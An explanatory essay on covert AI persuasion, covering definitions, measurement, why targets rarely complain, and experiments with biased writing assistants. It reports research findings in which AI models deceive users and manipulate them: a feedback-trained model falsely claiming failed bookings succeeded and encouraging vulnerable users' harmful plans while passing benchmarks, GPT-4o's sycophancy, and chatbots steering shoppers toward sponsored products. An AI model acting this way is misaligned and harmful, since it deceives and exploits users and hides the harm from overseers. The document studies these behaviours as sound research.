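# Covert AI persuasion that its targets do not detect

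## What covert AI persuasion is and what a target can fail to notice

Covert AI persuasion occurs when an AI system influences what people believe or choose without their noticing the influence's source, purpose, or effect. For example, a shopper asks a chatbot for a good novel, the chatbot promotes a title that its operator has marked as sponsored, and the shopper picks it without noticing the push. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 2,012 e-book readers, in which most of those the chatbot steered saw no bias in its advice.

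Hidden persuasion is much older than AI. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, add conversation to it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out that a chatbot can adjust its approach to each of the user's replies and, over a long exchange, persuade in steps too small for the user to notice. Most of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and their definitions have shaped much of the later research.

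### Source, aim and effect

Targets may not know that the source of a message is an AI. Suppose a campaign volunteer has a chatbot write a text urging people to vote for a party, then sends it unedited. Voters can tell that somebody wants their vote, but not that a chatbot wrote the text.

The aim goes unnoticed when people know they are dealing with an AI but not that it is steering them. The shopper was in this position, as were the participants in the experiment *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), who were told they would chat with an AI system, not a human, but were not told about its hidden incentive. An aim can be an instruction rather than something the model wants. In experiments, it is usually a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user types anything.

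The effect goes unnoticed when people do not realise that their view or choice has changed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested questions, some with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side. The tool's users moved towards its position, and a majority were unaware of the bias and of its influence on them.

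A target can have one of these gaps in knowledge without the others. The voter knows the aim but not the source, and the reverse is true of the shopper. Even someone who knows both can miss the effect. Cornell University's press release on the autocomplete experiments, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026), reports that participants did not notice their opinions shifting, and that telling some of them about the bias beforehand did not stop the shift. A notice such as "you are chatting with an AI" therefore discloses the source but not the aim or the effect.

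Influence on a choice is harder to detect than influence on an opinion. Someone whose opinion moves can, at least in principle, compare it with their earlier one, but the shopper had no earlier choice of book to compare with hers. The effect on her is the difference between the book she took and the book she would have taken on neutral advice. Nobody can observe that difference for a single person, so it can only be detected by comparing groups.

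### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed and colleagues define persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. This excludes coercion, which uses threats or incentives that nobody could refuse, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or impairs their reasoning by playing on biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the decision. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief, but much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a man may use his sister's guilt to get a loan from her without telling her anything false.

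Some philosophers hold that manipulation must be intentional and covert. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define it by an output's likely effect on its reader, so researchers don't have to settle whether a language model can intend anything. Their definition also doesn't require manipulation to be covert, a requirement that philosophers dispute.

Covert persuasion and manipulation therefore overlap but are not the same, and the exact border depends on the definition used. For example, a chatbot might give a shopper accurate and relevant reasons to buy a sponsored book without mentioning the sponsorship. This could count as rational persuasion under the 2024 definition, which is based only on the quality of the reasons. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, add that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, a standard the chatbot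 fails. The later definition seems better for this subject because a shopper who knew about the sponsor might well have given the same reasons less weight.

Both groups also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Process harm comes from the method itself, as when manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement, whatever the outcome. Outcome harm comes from what people go on to believe or do. On this account, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. In one example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and the person develops an eating disorder. Manipulation, in turn, may lead to no harmful outcome. The two methods are often used together, as when a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about his body. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that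 the distinction between the two methods, however important in theory, "is hard to sustain in practice".

A developer can rarely judge the outcomes of AI persuasion from the text alone, because they vary from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Manipulative technique is easier to look for in a transcript, but the law tends to go by outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

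Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, or how often a system uses manipulative techniques whether or not they work, as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, or how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after contact with the system, compared with a control group. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers had told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people's views or actions they changed on those policies, which suggests that the number of manipulative cues in a transcript is a poor guide to how many people a system has influenced.

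### Reading the numbers

In most persuasion experiments, participants mark their opinion on a scale, talk to an AI or read something, and then mark the scale again. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 people, used three sliders from 0 to 100 before the conversation and three after it.

The movement between the two markings can include more than the effect of the persuasion, because people's answers also shift for other reasons. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) shows why a comparison group matters, in a study that involved no AI. Its participants were 128 students with firm opinions on whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and each read a one-sided article on the research. On a nine-point scale, recoded so that 1 is the firmest opinion and 5 is "unsure", students who read an article supporting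 their view moved from an average of 2.06 to 2.48, becoming slightly less sure of it. The most likely reason is statistical, since people who give extreme answers once tend to give milder ones the next time. Students who read an article against their view moved 1.79 points, from 2.23 to 4.02. Subtracting the other group's 0.42 points leaves 1.37 points attributable to the opposing article.

Some studies measure opinions on a nine-point scale and others on a slider, so researchers often restate effects in standard deviations (SD). An effect in SD is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. In Wolfe and Williams's study, the two groups' averages differed by 1.54 points after reading, and the spread within each group was about 1.7 points, so the effect was roughly 0.9 SD. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On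 a 0–100 slider with a spread of 25 points, an effect of 0.2 SD is a difference of 5 points.

An effect size in standard deviations (SD) depends on which SD is used. Wolfe and Williams recruited only students with firm opinions, so the answers before reading had an SD of only about 0.9 points. Dividing the same 1.54-point change by that SD doubles the effect to about 1.8 SD, although the students' opinions changed no further.

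Effects on choices are usually measured in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages. In the book experiment, 22.4% of people who used an ordinary search page picked a sponsored title, compared with 61.2% of people whose chatbot was instructed to push one, a difference of 38.8 pp. The same result can be described as "nearly triple" or as an odds ratio (the measure Akbulut and colleagues prefer) of about 5.5. The percentage-point figure is the hardest to misread because it gives how many more people in every hundred made the choice.

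Cut-offs can also mislead about how much a belief has changed. Akbulut and colleagues count a belief as flipped when it crosses the middle of their 0–100 scale towards the side the model argued for, so a shift from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a shift from 10 to 45 does not.

In Akbulut and colleagues' studies, the control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results compare a conversation with one-sided reading, not with no material at all. The model appeared least persuasive on health, where participants chose between food supplements, but this may be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive.

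### Asking people what they noticed

Awareness is harder to measure than attitude, because asking people whether a chatbot was trying to influence them makes them wonder whether it was. *Toward Meaningful Transparency* asked participants after the conversation to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion". The average was 4.87, a little above the midpoint. That average does not distinguish people who suspected this during the conversation from people who found the idea plausible only once they had read it.

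Researchers have several partial solutions to this problem. One is to ask about bias late in the study. Salvi and colleagues let shoppers finish the task and answer questions about satisfaction before asking whether they had noticed any bias. Because a yes can be a guess, those who said yes then had to point out the favoured books. Among people who had used the search page and reported bias, only 24.4% of the books they pointed out were sponsored, barely above the 20% expected by chance.

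These shoppers may have been more suspicious than ordinary ones. They had all agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and a survey before the task had asked whether they worried about AI influencing their decisions more than they realised. If this affected detection, it probably raised it, and real customers would notice less.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes an interview study in which researchers revealed a chatbot's conversational strategies to its users in stages. The researchers wanted to record each user's own account of who had been leading whom, before the explanation could influence that account. They left the full debriefing, in which they told participants what they had done to them and why, until last.

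The order of events also limits what a study can show. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), participants talked in virtual reality to a chatbot that, in some conversations, received their heart rate and pupil data. Every participant had the uninformed conversations before the informed ones, since people can't unlearn what they've been told. The researchers therefore do not attribute the difference between the two halves to awareness, because by the second half participants were also more practiced and perhaps more bored. A cleaner comparison would randomly assign people to an informed or an uninformed group.

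People who are asked whether they changed their minds may also misremember what they thought before. After reading an article, Wolfe and Williams's students tried to reproduce the answer they had given at the start of term. Those who read the opposing article had moved from 2.23 to 4.02, but they remembered starting at 3.58. Their recalled answers therefore implied a change of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual 1.79. Some of this is plain forgetting, as seven to eleven weeks had passed. But students who read the agreeable article waited just as long and misremembered by only 0.42 points, compared with 1.35 for the opposing group. Wolfe and Williams draw on Ross's 1989 theory that people reconstruct an old opinion from their present one and often assume that they have stayed the same. A safer method, which Wolfe and Williams used, is to record people's first answer, ask them later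 to recall it, and compare the two.

### How developers hear of harm

There is no record of what ordinary users of a released chatbot thought before they used it. Its developer usually learns of harm through user reports, thumbs-down ratings, press coverage or lawsuits. Users send a report when they suspect something and press the thumbs-down button when they dislike an answer. Journalists need an event to cover, such as the case El-Sayed and colleagues mention of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. People who sue must be able to name an injury and trace it to the system. Developers could read the conversations themselves, but El-Sayed and colleagues observe that there are so many that they go without human review.

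## Why a persuaded person has no reason to complain

User reports, press stories and lawsuits all begin with someone who thinks something went wrong. Covert persuasion leaves few such people. Before a developer receives a complaint, a person has to notice that their view or choice has changed, trace the change to the AI, judge the influence wrongful, and bother to report it. The more completely the persuasion has worked, the less likely its target is to complete all four steps.

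### The arithmetic of a complaint

The expected number of complaints is a product:

complaints = people affected × P(notice) × P(trace) × P(judge wrongful) × P(report)

Each probability applies only to people who got past the earlier steps. P(trace), for instance, is the share who connect the change with the AI among those who noticed a change. Because the terms multiply, one very small term keeps the total near zero.

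Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has changed the views of 10,000 people. If 15% of them notice a change, that makes 1,500 people. If half of those trace the change to the chatbot and think it did something wrong, 750 remain. If 2% of the 750 send a report, the developer receives 15. Now suppose that a later version changes just as many people's views, but more subtly, so that only 5% notice. The same steps give 500 people, then 250, then 5 reports, so complaints fall by two thirds.

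Estimating harm from complaints is no easier. A developer with 15 reports would have to divide by probabilities that nobody has measured. With the other invented figures unchanged, 15 reports could come from 3,000 affected people if half of them notice, or from 30,000 if 5% do.

People whom the chatbot failed to persuade can complain too. They only need to notice that the chatbot was pushing them, not any change in themselves. The table uses invented figures again to compare a clumsy chatbot with a subtle one. As before, half of the people who notice something blame the system, and 2% of those report it.

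| | Clumsy version | Subtle version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Users whose view changes | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Share of them who notice | 15% | 5% |
| Complaints from them | 15 | 10 |
| Users whose view does not change | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Share of them who spot the attempt | 20% | 2% |
| Complaints from them | 180 | 16 |
| All complaints | 195 | 26 |

Over 90% of the complaints about the clumsy version come from people it failed to persuade. If a developer replaced it with the subtle version, complaints would drop by 87% while the number of people persuaded doubled. Complaints would fall similarly if the developer removed the manipulation, so we cannot tell from the number of complaints which change the developer made.

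Complaints can also come from people nobody steered. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, for example, some users of the ordinary search page reported bias. A developer who investigated a large number of bias reports would find many false alarms and might reasonably start to discount the rest.

### Missing a change in one's own mind

How small P(notice) is depends on how well people keep track of their own opinions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell that tested this. Participants wrote essays arguing against their own position. People who do this believing they chose to freely tend to move towards the position they argued for, and these participants did. Bem and McConnell then asked them what their attitude had been a week earlier. A control group answered accurately, but the participants whose attitudes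 had moved gave their new attitude as the old one.

In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman got a similar result from spoken argument, which is closer to a conversation with a chatbot. They asked high-school students about bussing, the policy of transporting children to schools outside their own area to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, they put students who agreed with each other into small discussion groups, each with a confederate who posed as a participant and argued strongly for the opposite view. The students moved towards the confederate's position. Wolfe and Williams write that the students' memories of their earlier attitudes were closer to their new attitudes than to the ones they had reported. A control group that had no discussion remembered correctly, according to the psychologist Jeremy Dean in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*. Students who had taken part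 in the discussion said that it hadn't changed their views much and, if anything, had confirmed them.

A student in that position would have no reason to complain, because as far as she can tell, she has had a pleasant talk with people who agree with her.

These students did not suspect that the discussion was meant to change their minds. Dean thinks that people would remember long-held and emotional attitudes better. Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as their topic partly because most undergraduates have no children and so probably don't have strong views on it. Misremembering may be worst for opinions that people care little about, but people ask chatbots about many such matters, such as which phone to buy or what to think of a local planning dispute.

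Asking people whether they have changed their minds is not much better. Wolfe and Williams cite three earlier studies that compared people's own sense of how much their views had changed with their answers before and after, with inconsistent results. To complain, a person would have to make the same self-assessment without being asked.

People's behaviour can change without changing what they report about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray with people who were afraid of snakes. The participants watched slides of snakes, mixed with slides of the word "shock" that came just before a real electric shock. They heard what they believed was their own heartbeat speed up for the shock slides and stay level for the snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were meaningless.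 Yet their answers to the researchers' questions showed no drop in their fear of snakes.

Nisbett and Wilson collected every experiment of this general kind that they could find. In most of them, people's behaviour or bodily reactions changed but their descriptions of their feelings did not. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the researchers for the correlation within each group between what people said and what they did. Only three still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero. This doesn't prove that people felt nothing, since a rating scale may be less sensitive than a measure of how close someone will go to a snake, but a complaint form is even less sensitive than a rating scale.

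### Failing to recognise a reversed opinion

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, yet no experimental programme was continuing it. Their group at Lund University had found a way to continue it by giving people something other than what they had chosen and watching whether they noticed. People often didn't notice, and went on to give reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

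In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) surveyed 160 people in a park about their moral opinions, using a paper form on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). One statement was that the government ought to be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when people turned the page over. Underneath were the same statements, but two had their meaning reversed, so that "forbidden" had become "permitted". The researchers then asked people to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. 69% accepted at least one of the two reversed opinions as their own, and many argued for it coherently. People with more extreme ratings noticed more often, but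 even those who had chosen 1 or 9 for a statement missed about a third of the reversals.

During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, asked people which of two coalitions they intended to vote for and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the two. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other coalition and stuck it over the first. This altered an average of 6.8 answers per person. When asked to justify the altered answers, participants corrected only 22% of them. The experimenter then added up the answers with each participant, and 92% accepted a total that placed them in the opposite political camp. People who were strongly interested in politics or certain of their views were no better at noticing the changes.

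The participants then marked their voting intention again. It had moved an average of 15.9 points towards the false total on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points among 47 people whose answers nobody had altered. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other. The researchers' headline figure of 48% open to changing sides is less striking than it looks, because it includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. Since the researchers explained the trick at the end of the session, the study cannot show whether the shift would have lasted.

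The effect may also not carry over to other countries. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the method in Argentina, face to face and online, and found no change in voting intentions. They also found that people were less confident about altered answers than about unaltered ones, even when they hadn't detected the alteration. So an unnoticed change may leave some trace. A developer could look for it by asking about confidence in a survey, but a vague loss of confidence is unlikely to make anyone complain.

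### Blaming something else

People can notice that something is off without tracing it to its cause. In the Swedish voting study, 53% of the participants with altered sheets, about 60 people, corrected at least one answer. All of them blamed their own mistake in reading the question or filling in the scale. Only one person suspected that the researchers had tampered with her answers. If tracing were that rare in the invented example above, only 25 of the 1,500 people who noticed a change would suspect the chatbot, and the developer could expect an average of 0.5 complaints.

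Nisbett and Wilson's theory helps explain this. They argue that when people say why they did something, they mostly report what would plausibly cause a person to do it, rather than consulting a memory of how they decided. Their answers are therefore wrong when the real cause is neither conspicuous nor plausible. People misread forms more often than researchers swap them by sleight of hand, so misreading seems the more plausible explanation. Someone who leaves a conversation keener on a brand of running shoes will likewise think of ordinary explanations, such as the shoe's good reviews, well before it occurs to her that an operator had told the chatbot to promote it.

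The theory's best-known illustration is a study in which people chose among identical pairs of stockings, tended to favour the pair on the right, and never mentioned position as a reason. Many writers have taken this to show that introspection is untrustworthy, but *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that they mistake what introspection was supposed to examine. The case about complaints can hold even if this objection is right, because it requires only that people often name the wrong cause, whether or not their introspection is to blame.

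Nisbett and Wilson's account also suggests that people should identify what influenced them correctly when they already know that such things happen. Two American experiments on choice blindness fit this. Participants corrected 12% of the altered answers in one, which used a paper trick, and 41% in the other, which used a computer. *Depolarizing American voters*, which reports both, suggests that this is because everyone has seen a computer malfunction but nobody expects the contents of a sheet of paper to change. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of alterations and whether people explained themselves in speech or in writing, so this is only one possible reason. If it is correct, news stories about sponsored chatbots would make users quicker to suspect them, and complaints could rise without any rise in manipulation.

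### Knowing the cause and not minding

A person can notice that her opinion has changed, correctly identify the chatbot that changed it, and still see nothing to object to. If it convinced her that rent control reduces the supply of housing, she will tend to think it taught her something, because she now judges the conversation as someone who holds that belief. To find fault with the conversation, she would have to learn something about the method, for example that the operator had told the chatbot to argue only that side.

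*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn, over a lifetime, what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. When a shop assistant praises a customer's coat, the customer may take it as kindness. If he then realises that the assistant uses compliments to sell, the compliment means something different to him, and he may well trust both the remark and the shop less. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning, and a complaint about persuasion generally depends on such a change.

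Their model concerns advertising and selling, where buyers have had years of practice and usually know there is a seller. A chatbot's users have had much less practice, and most of what the chatbot does for them is real help. Its replies also lack the usual signs of a sales pitch, such as a salesperson's commission or a brand name on a shop door.

People often object once someone tells them about the persuasion. Reddit users, for example, were angry when they learned that University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written comments among theirs. So silence before disclosure is poor evidence of consent.

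Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden, and the answer affects how to interpret complaints. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online manipulation in 2019, hold that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of what is influencing the decision and could not easily become aware of it. Michael Klenk replied in 2022 that manipulation can also be open. In his view, influence is manipulative when the person exerting it does not care whether it gives the target good reasons, as long as it works. For example, if a mother says "Go on, enjoy your holiday, I'll be fine alone", her son may see what she is doing and still cancel the trip.

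A defender of the hidden-influence view could answer that the son doesn't fully see how the remark works on him, or that the remark is pressure, not manipulation. The first answer uses "hidden" very loosely, since the son could probably explain the tactic himself. The second is more a choice about how to use the word "manipulation" than a discovery about the mother. Klenk's view fits ordinary usage better. Akbulut and colleagues cite both 2019 and 2022 papers in support of the same definition and don't address the dispute.

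If Susser and his co-authors are right, nobody can complain about a manipulation while it is working on them. Only people on whom it failed or who found out later can complain, so a developer who receives no complaints may have a system that doesn't manipulate users or one that manipulates them successfully. If Klenk is right, some targets see what is happening and can say so. For example, a companion chatbot that tells a departing user how lonely it will be is using an open tactic, and users who dislike it can report it that day. Complaints can then help a developer detect guilt-tripping and nagging, but they are still little help in detecting slanted advice, so the two views have much the same implications for covert persuasion.

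### Training a model on approval

P(notice), the probability that a person notices the persuasion, depends on the model as well as the person. Developers can lower it unintentionally when they train models on user feedback. A thumbs-down is the easiest complaint to make, and a model trained to get thumbs-up and avoid thumbs-down will move away from whatever users notice and dislike, but the ratings won't train it to avoid harm that users don't notice.

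Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a model is trained on user feedback. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those with high and low ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. They used four kinds of conversation: talking over a personal problem, booking travel, asking whether to try something harmful, and asking about politics.

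When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence when users said they wanted encouragement. In the booking conversations, the reservation tool always failed, and users couldn't see this. They tended to give a thumbs-down when the model reported the error, so it learned to say the booking had gone through.

Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction. The researchers therefore reran the personal-problem conversations with only a small share of such users, whom they call "gameable". The model was given a short background description of each user, which implied that gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while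 giving everyone else sound advice. It did the same in another test, where the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible.

That pattern is close to the worst case for a complaint system. Out of 10,000 users, 9,800 get good advice and have nothing to report, while the other 200 get bad advice and give it a thumbs-up. Standard tests miss the problem too. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth), the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the one the researchers started from.

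The researchers also tried to fix the problem by having a second model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking conversations this stopped the lying, but the model then learned to talk people out of travelling, by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. A traveller whose booking doesn't exist will find out by the time they reach the airport and will know whom to blame, but one who decided to stay at home has no missing booking to discover. In terms of the complaint formula, the screening left the steering in place and removed most of the chance that anyone would notice it. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little for the personal-problem conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it did improve the benchmark scores.

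The study involved no real people. The researchers built in both the susceptible users and the reward for exploiting them, so the results show what training can do if such users exist but don't measure how common they are. The researchers concede that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful act and then rated the chatbot more highly. Conversations were also only one or two turns long, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten. However, the training method was simple, and the same kinds of behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model. Ratings from real users also give the worry some support, since Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found above-average approval for riskier conversations with Anthropic's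 Claude.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, partly on its users' ratings, and this time people complained at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update in late April made the model markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

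The update added a training reward for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small group and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

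The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users objected that the praise was absurd. On OpenAI's own forum, a user in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine, and described this as manipulation. Others tested the model's limits. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT wrote. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

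So complaints can work within days. OpenAI says it was watching internal signals as well as user feedback that weekend, so the complaints may not have been the only reason it acted, but they were loud and identified the right problem.

The complaints about the flattery worked in large part because users only had to notice a change in the chatbot, not in themselves. The change arrived within two days, so regular users could compare ChatGPT's replies with those of the week before. The shopper with the sponsored novel had no such comparison. The flattery also reached users in general, unlike the behaviour of Williams and Carroll's model, which 98% of users never encountered. People could therefore post screenshots and find that strangers were getting the same treatment. The praise was easy to trace because it appeared in the chatbot's own replies, and users could object to being called divine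 without a theory of manipulation.

ChatGPT's large number of users also helped expose the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, put that number at 500 million a week. If the update had affected just 1% of them, and one in every 667 affected people had complained, as in the invented example, there would have been about 7,500 complaints. With that many users, complaints can show that a problem exists even when very few affected people complain, but not how large the problem is.

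The flattery had also failed on most of the people quoted in these complaints. The forum poster found the praise ridiculous, and the user with the pretend eating disorder was running a test. Users who believed the praise, or who acted on an impulse that ChatGPT had endorsed, had much less reason to complain. Some of them may have pressed the thumbs-up button. OpenAI's account gives no estimate of how many such users there were.

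Since then, OpenAI has said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and will hold back a model based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results look good. Both changes should help catch another sycophantic model. But a model that politely steered one shopper in fifty towards a sponsor's product could pass a sycophancy test, seem normal to an expert tester, and score well with shoppers in A/B tests.

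## Experiments with biased writing assistants and biased advice

Randomised experiments can reveal steering that nobody notices, which complaints and ratings cannot. Researchers give a biased assistant to one group but not to another, then compare what the two groups think. In the experiments closest to everyday software, people write about a public question while an AI suggests ways to finish their sentences that favour one side. The AI never argues with the writers, and they can ignore every suggestion.

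### Essays about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society for about half of these writers, and that it is bad for the others. GPT-3's suggestions still tended to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the full-sentence suggestions supported the intended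 side.

Independent judges then labelled the essays sentence by sentence. People with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the negative assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of those with the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Overall, the positive assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 SD, and the negative assistant shifted them by 0.19 SD the other way. Because the two assistants had opposite effects, simply having an assistant can't explain both results.

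Some of the slant in the essays came from participants accepting suggestions because it was easier than writing. Those who finished in under 160 seconds were more affected than those who took four to six minutes, though the slower writers still showed a clear effect. But on average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. Convenience is also a poor explanation for the survey answers, since ticking one box takes no more effort than ticking another.

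Few writers objected to the assistant's slant. Of the writers who agreed with its view, 10% denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced.

### The 2026 autocomplete experiments

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including Jakesch, published their two autocomplete experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The psychology journalist Dolan (2026) gives the fullest news account in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided, a second received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and a third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments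 before writing without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a question about testing, hidden among unrelated survey questions.

People who had used the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"). If the standard deviation of individual answers was around 1.2 points, this difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly twice the effect found in 2023 on opinions about social media.

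The autocomplete also shifted people's views more than the list did, which suggests that an argument is more persuasive when people meet it mid-sentence as they write. The comparison is imperfect, because the autocomplete kept producing new suggestions fitted to what the person had just typed, so its users may have seen more arguments, and more relevant ones, than the people with the list.

Roughly 30% of the autocomplete group accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted as well. Because these people chose to refuse the text, they may have differed from the other writers to begin with. But in the 2023 experiment, most of the people who rejected the assistant's suggestions disagreed with it. If the same was true here, the people who refused started further from the AI's position than average, so it is harder to attribute their ending up closer to it to a prior difference.

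The second experiment had 1,097 participants, and the researchers recorded their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards the side it favoured, while unaided writers' opinions did not shift.

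Recording opinions in advance fixed a weakness of the 2023 experiment, in which Jakesch and colleagues asked people to recall their earlier opinions only afterwards. The assistant had shifted those recollections too, by 0.14 SD. Wolfe and Williams found the same kind of misremembering in their students.

Science News reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". According to Dolan, most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

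### Warnings that did not help

The researchers expected people who knew about the bias to resist it, so in the second experiment they warned some participants before the writing task and debriefed others straight after it. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Accounts of the warning differ. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would give a writer nothing in particular to correct for. Dolan describes an explicit warning that the tool was biased, and Naaman's own account agrees. So the result probably applies to specific warnings as well as vague ones, but it does not show that warnings have no effect. If the researchers divided the 1,097 people evenly between unaided writing, the assistant alone, a warning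 and a debriefing, each group had about 275 people, and a one-quarter reduction in the shift could easily have gone undetected.

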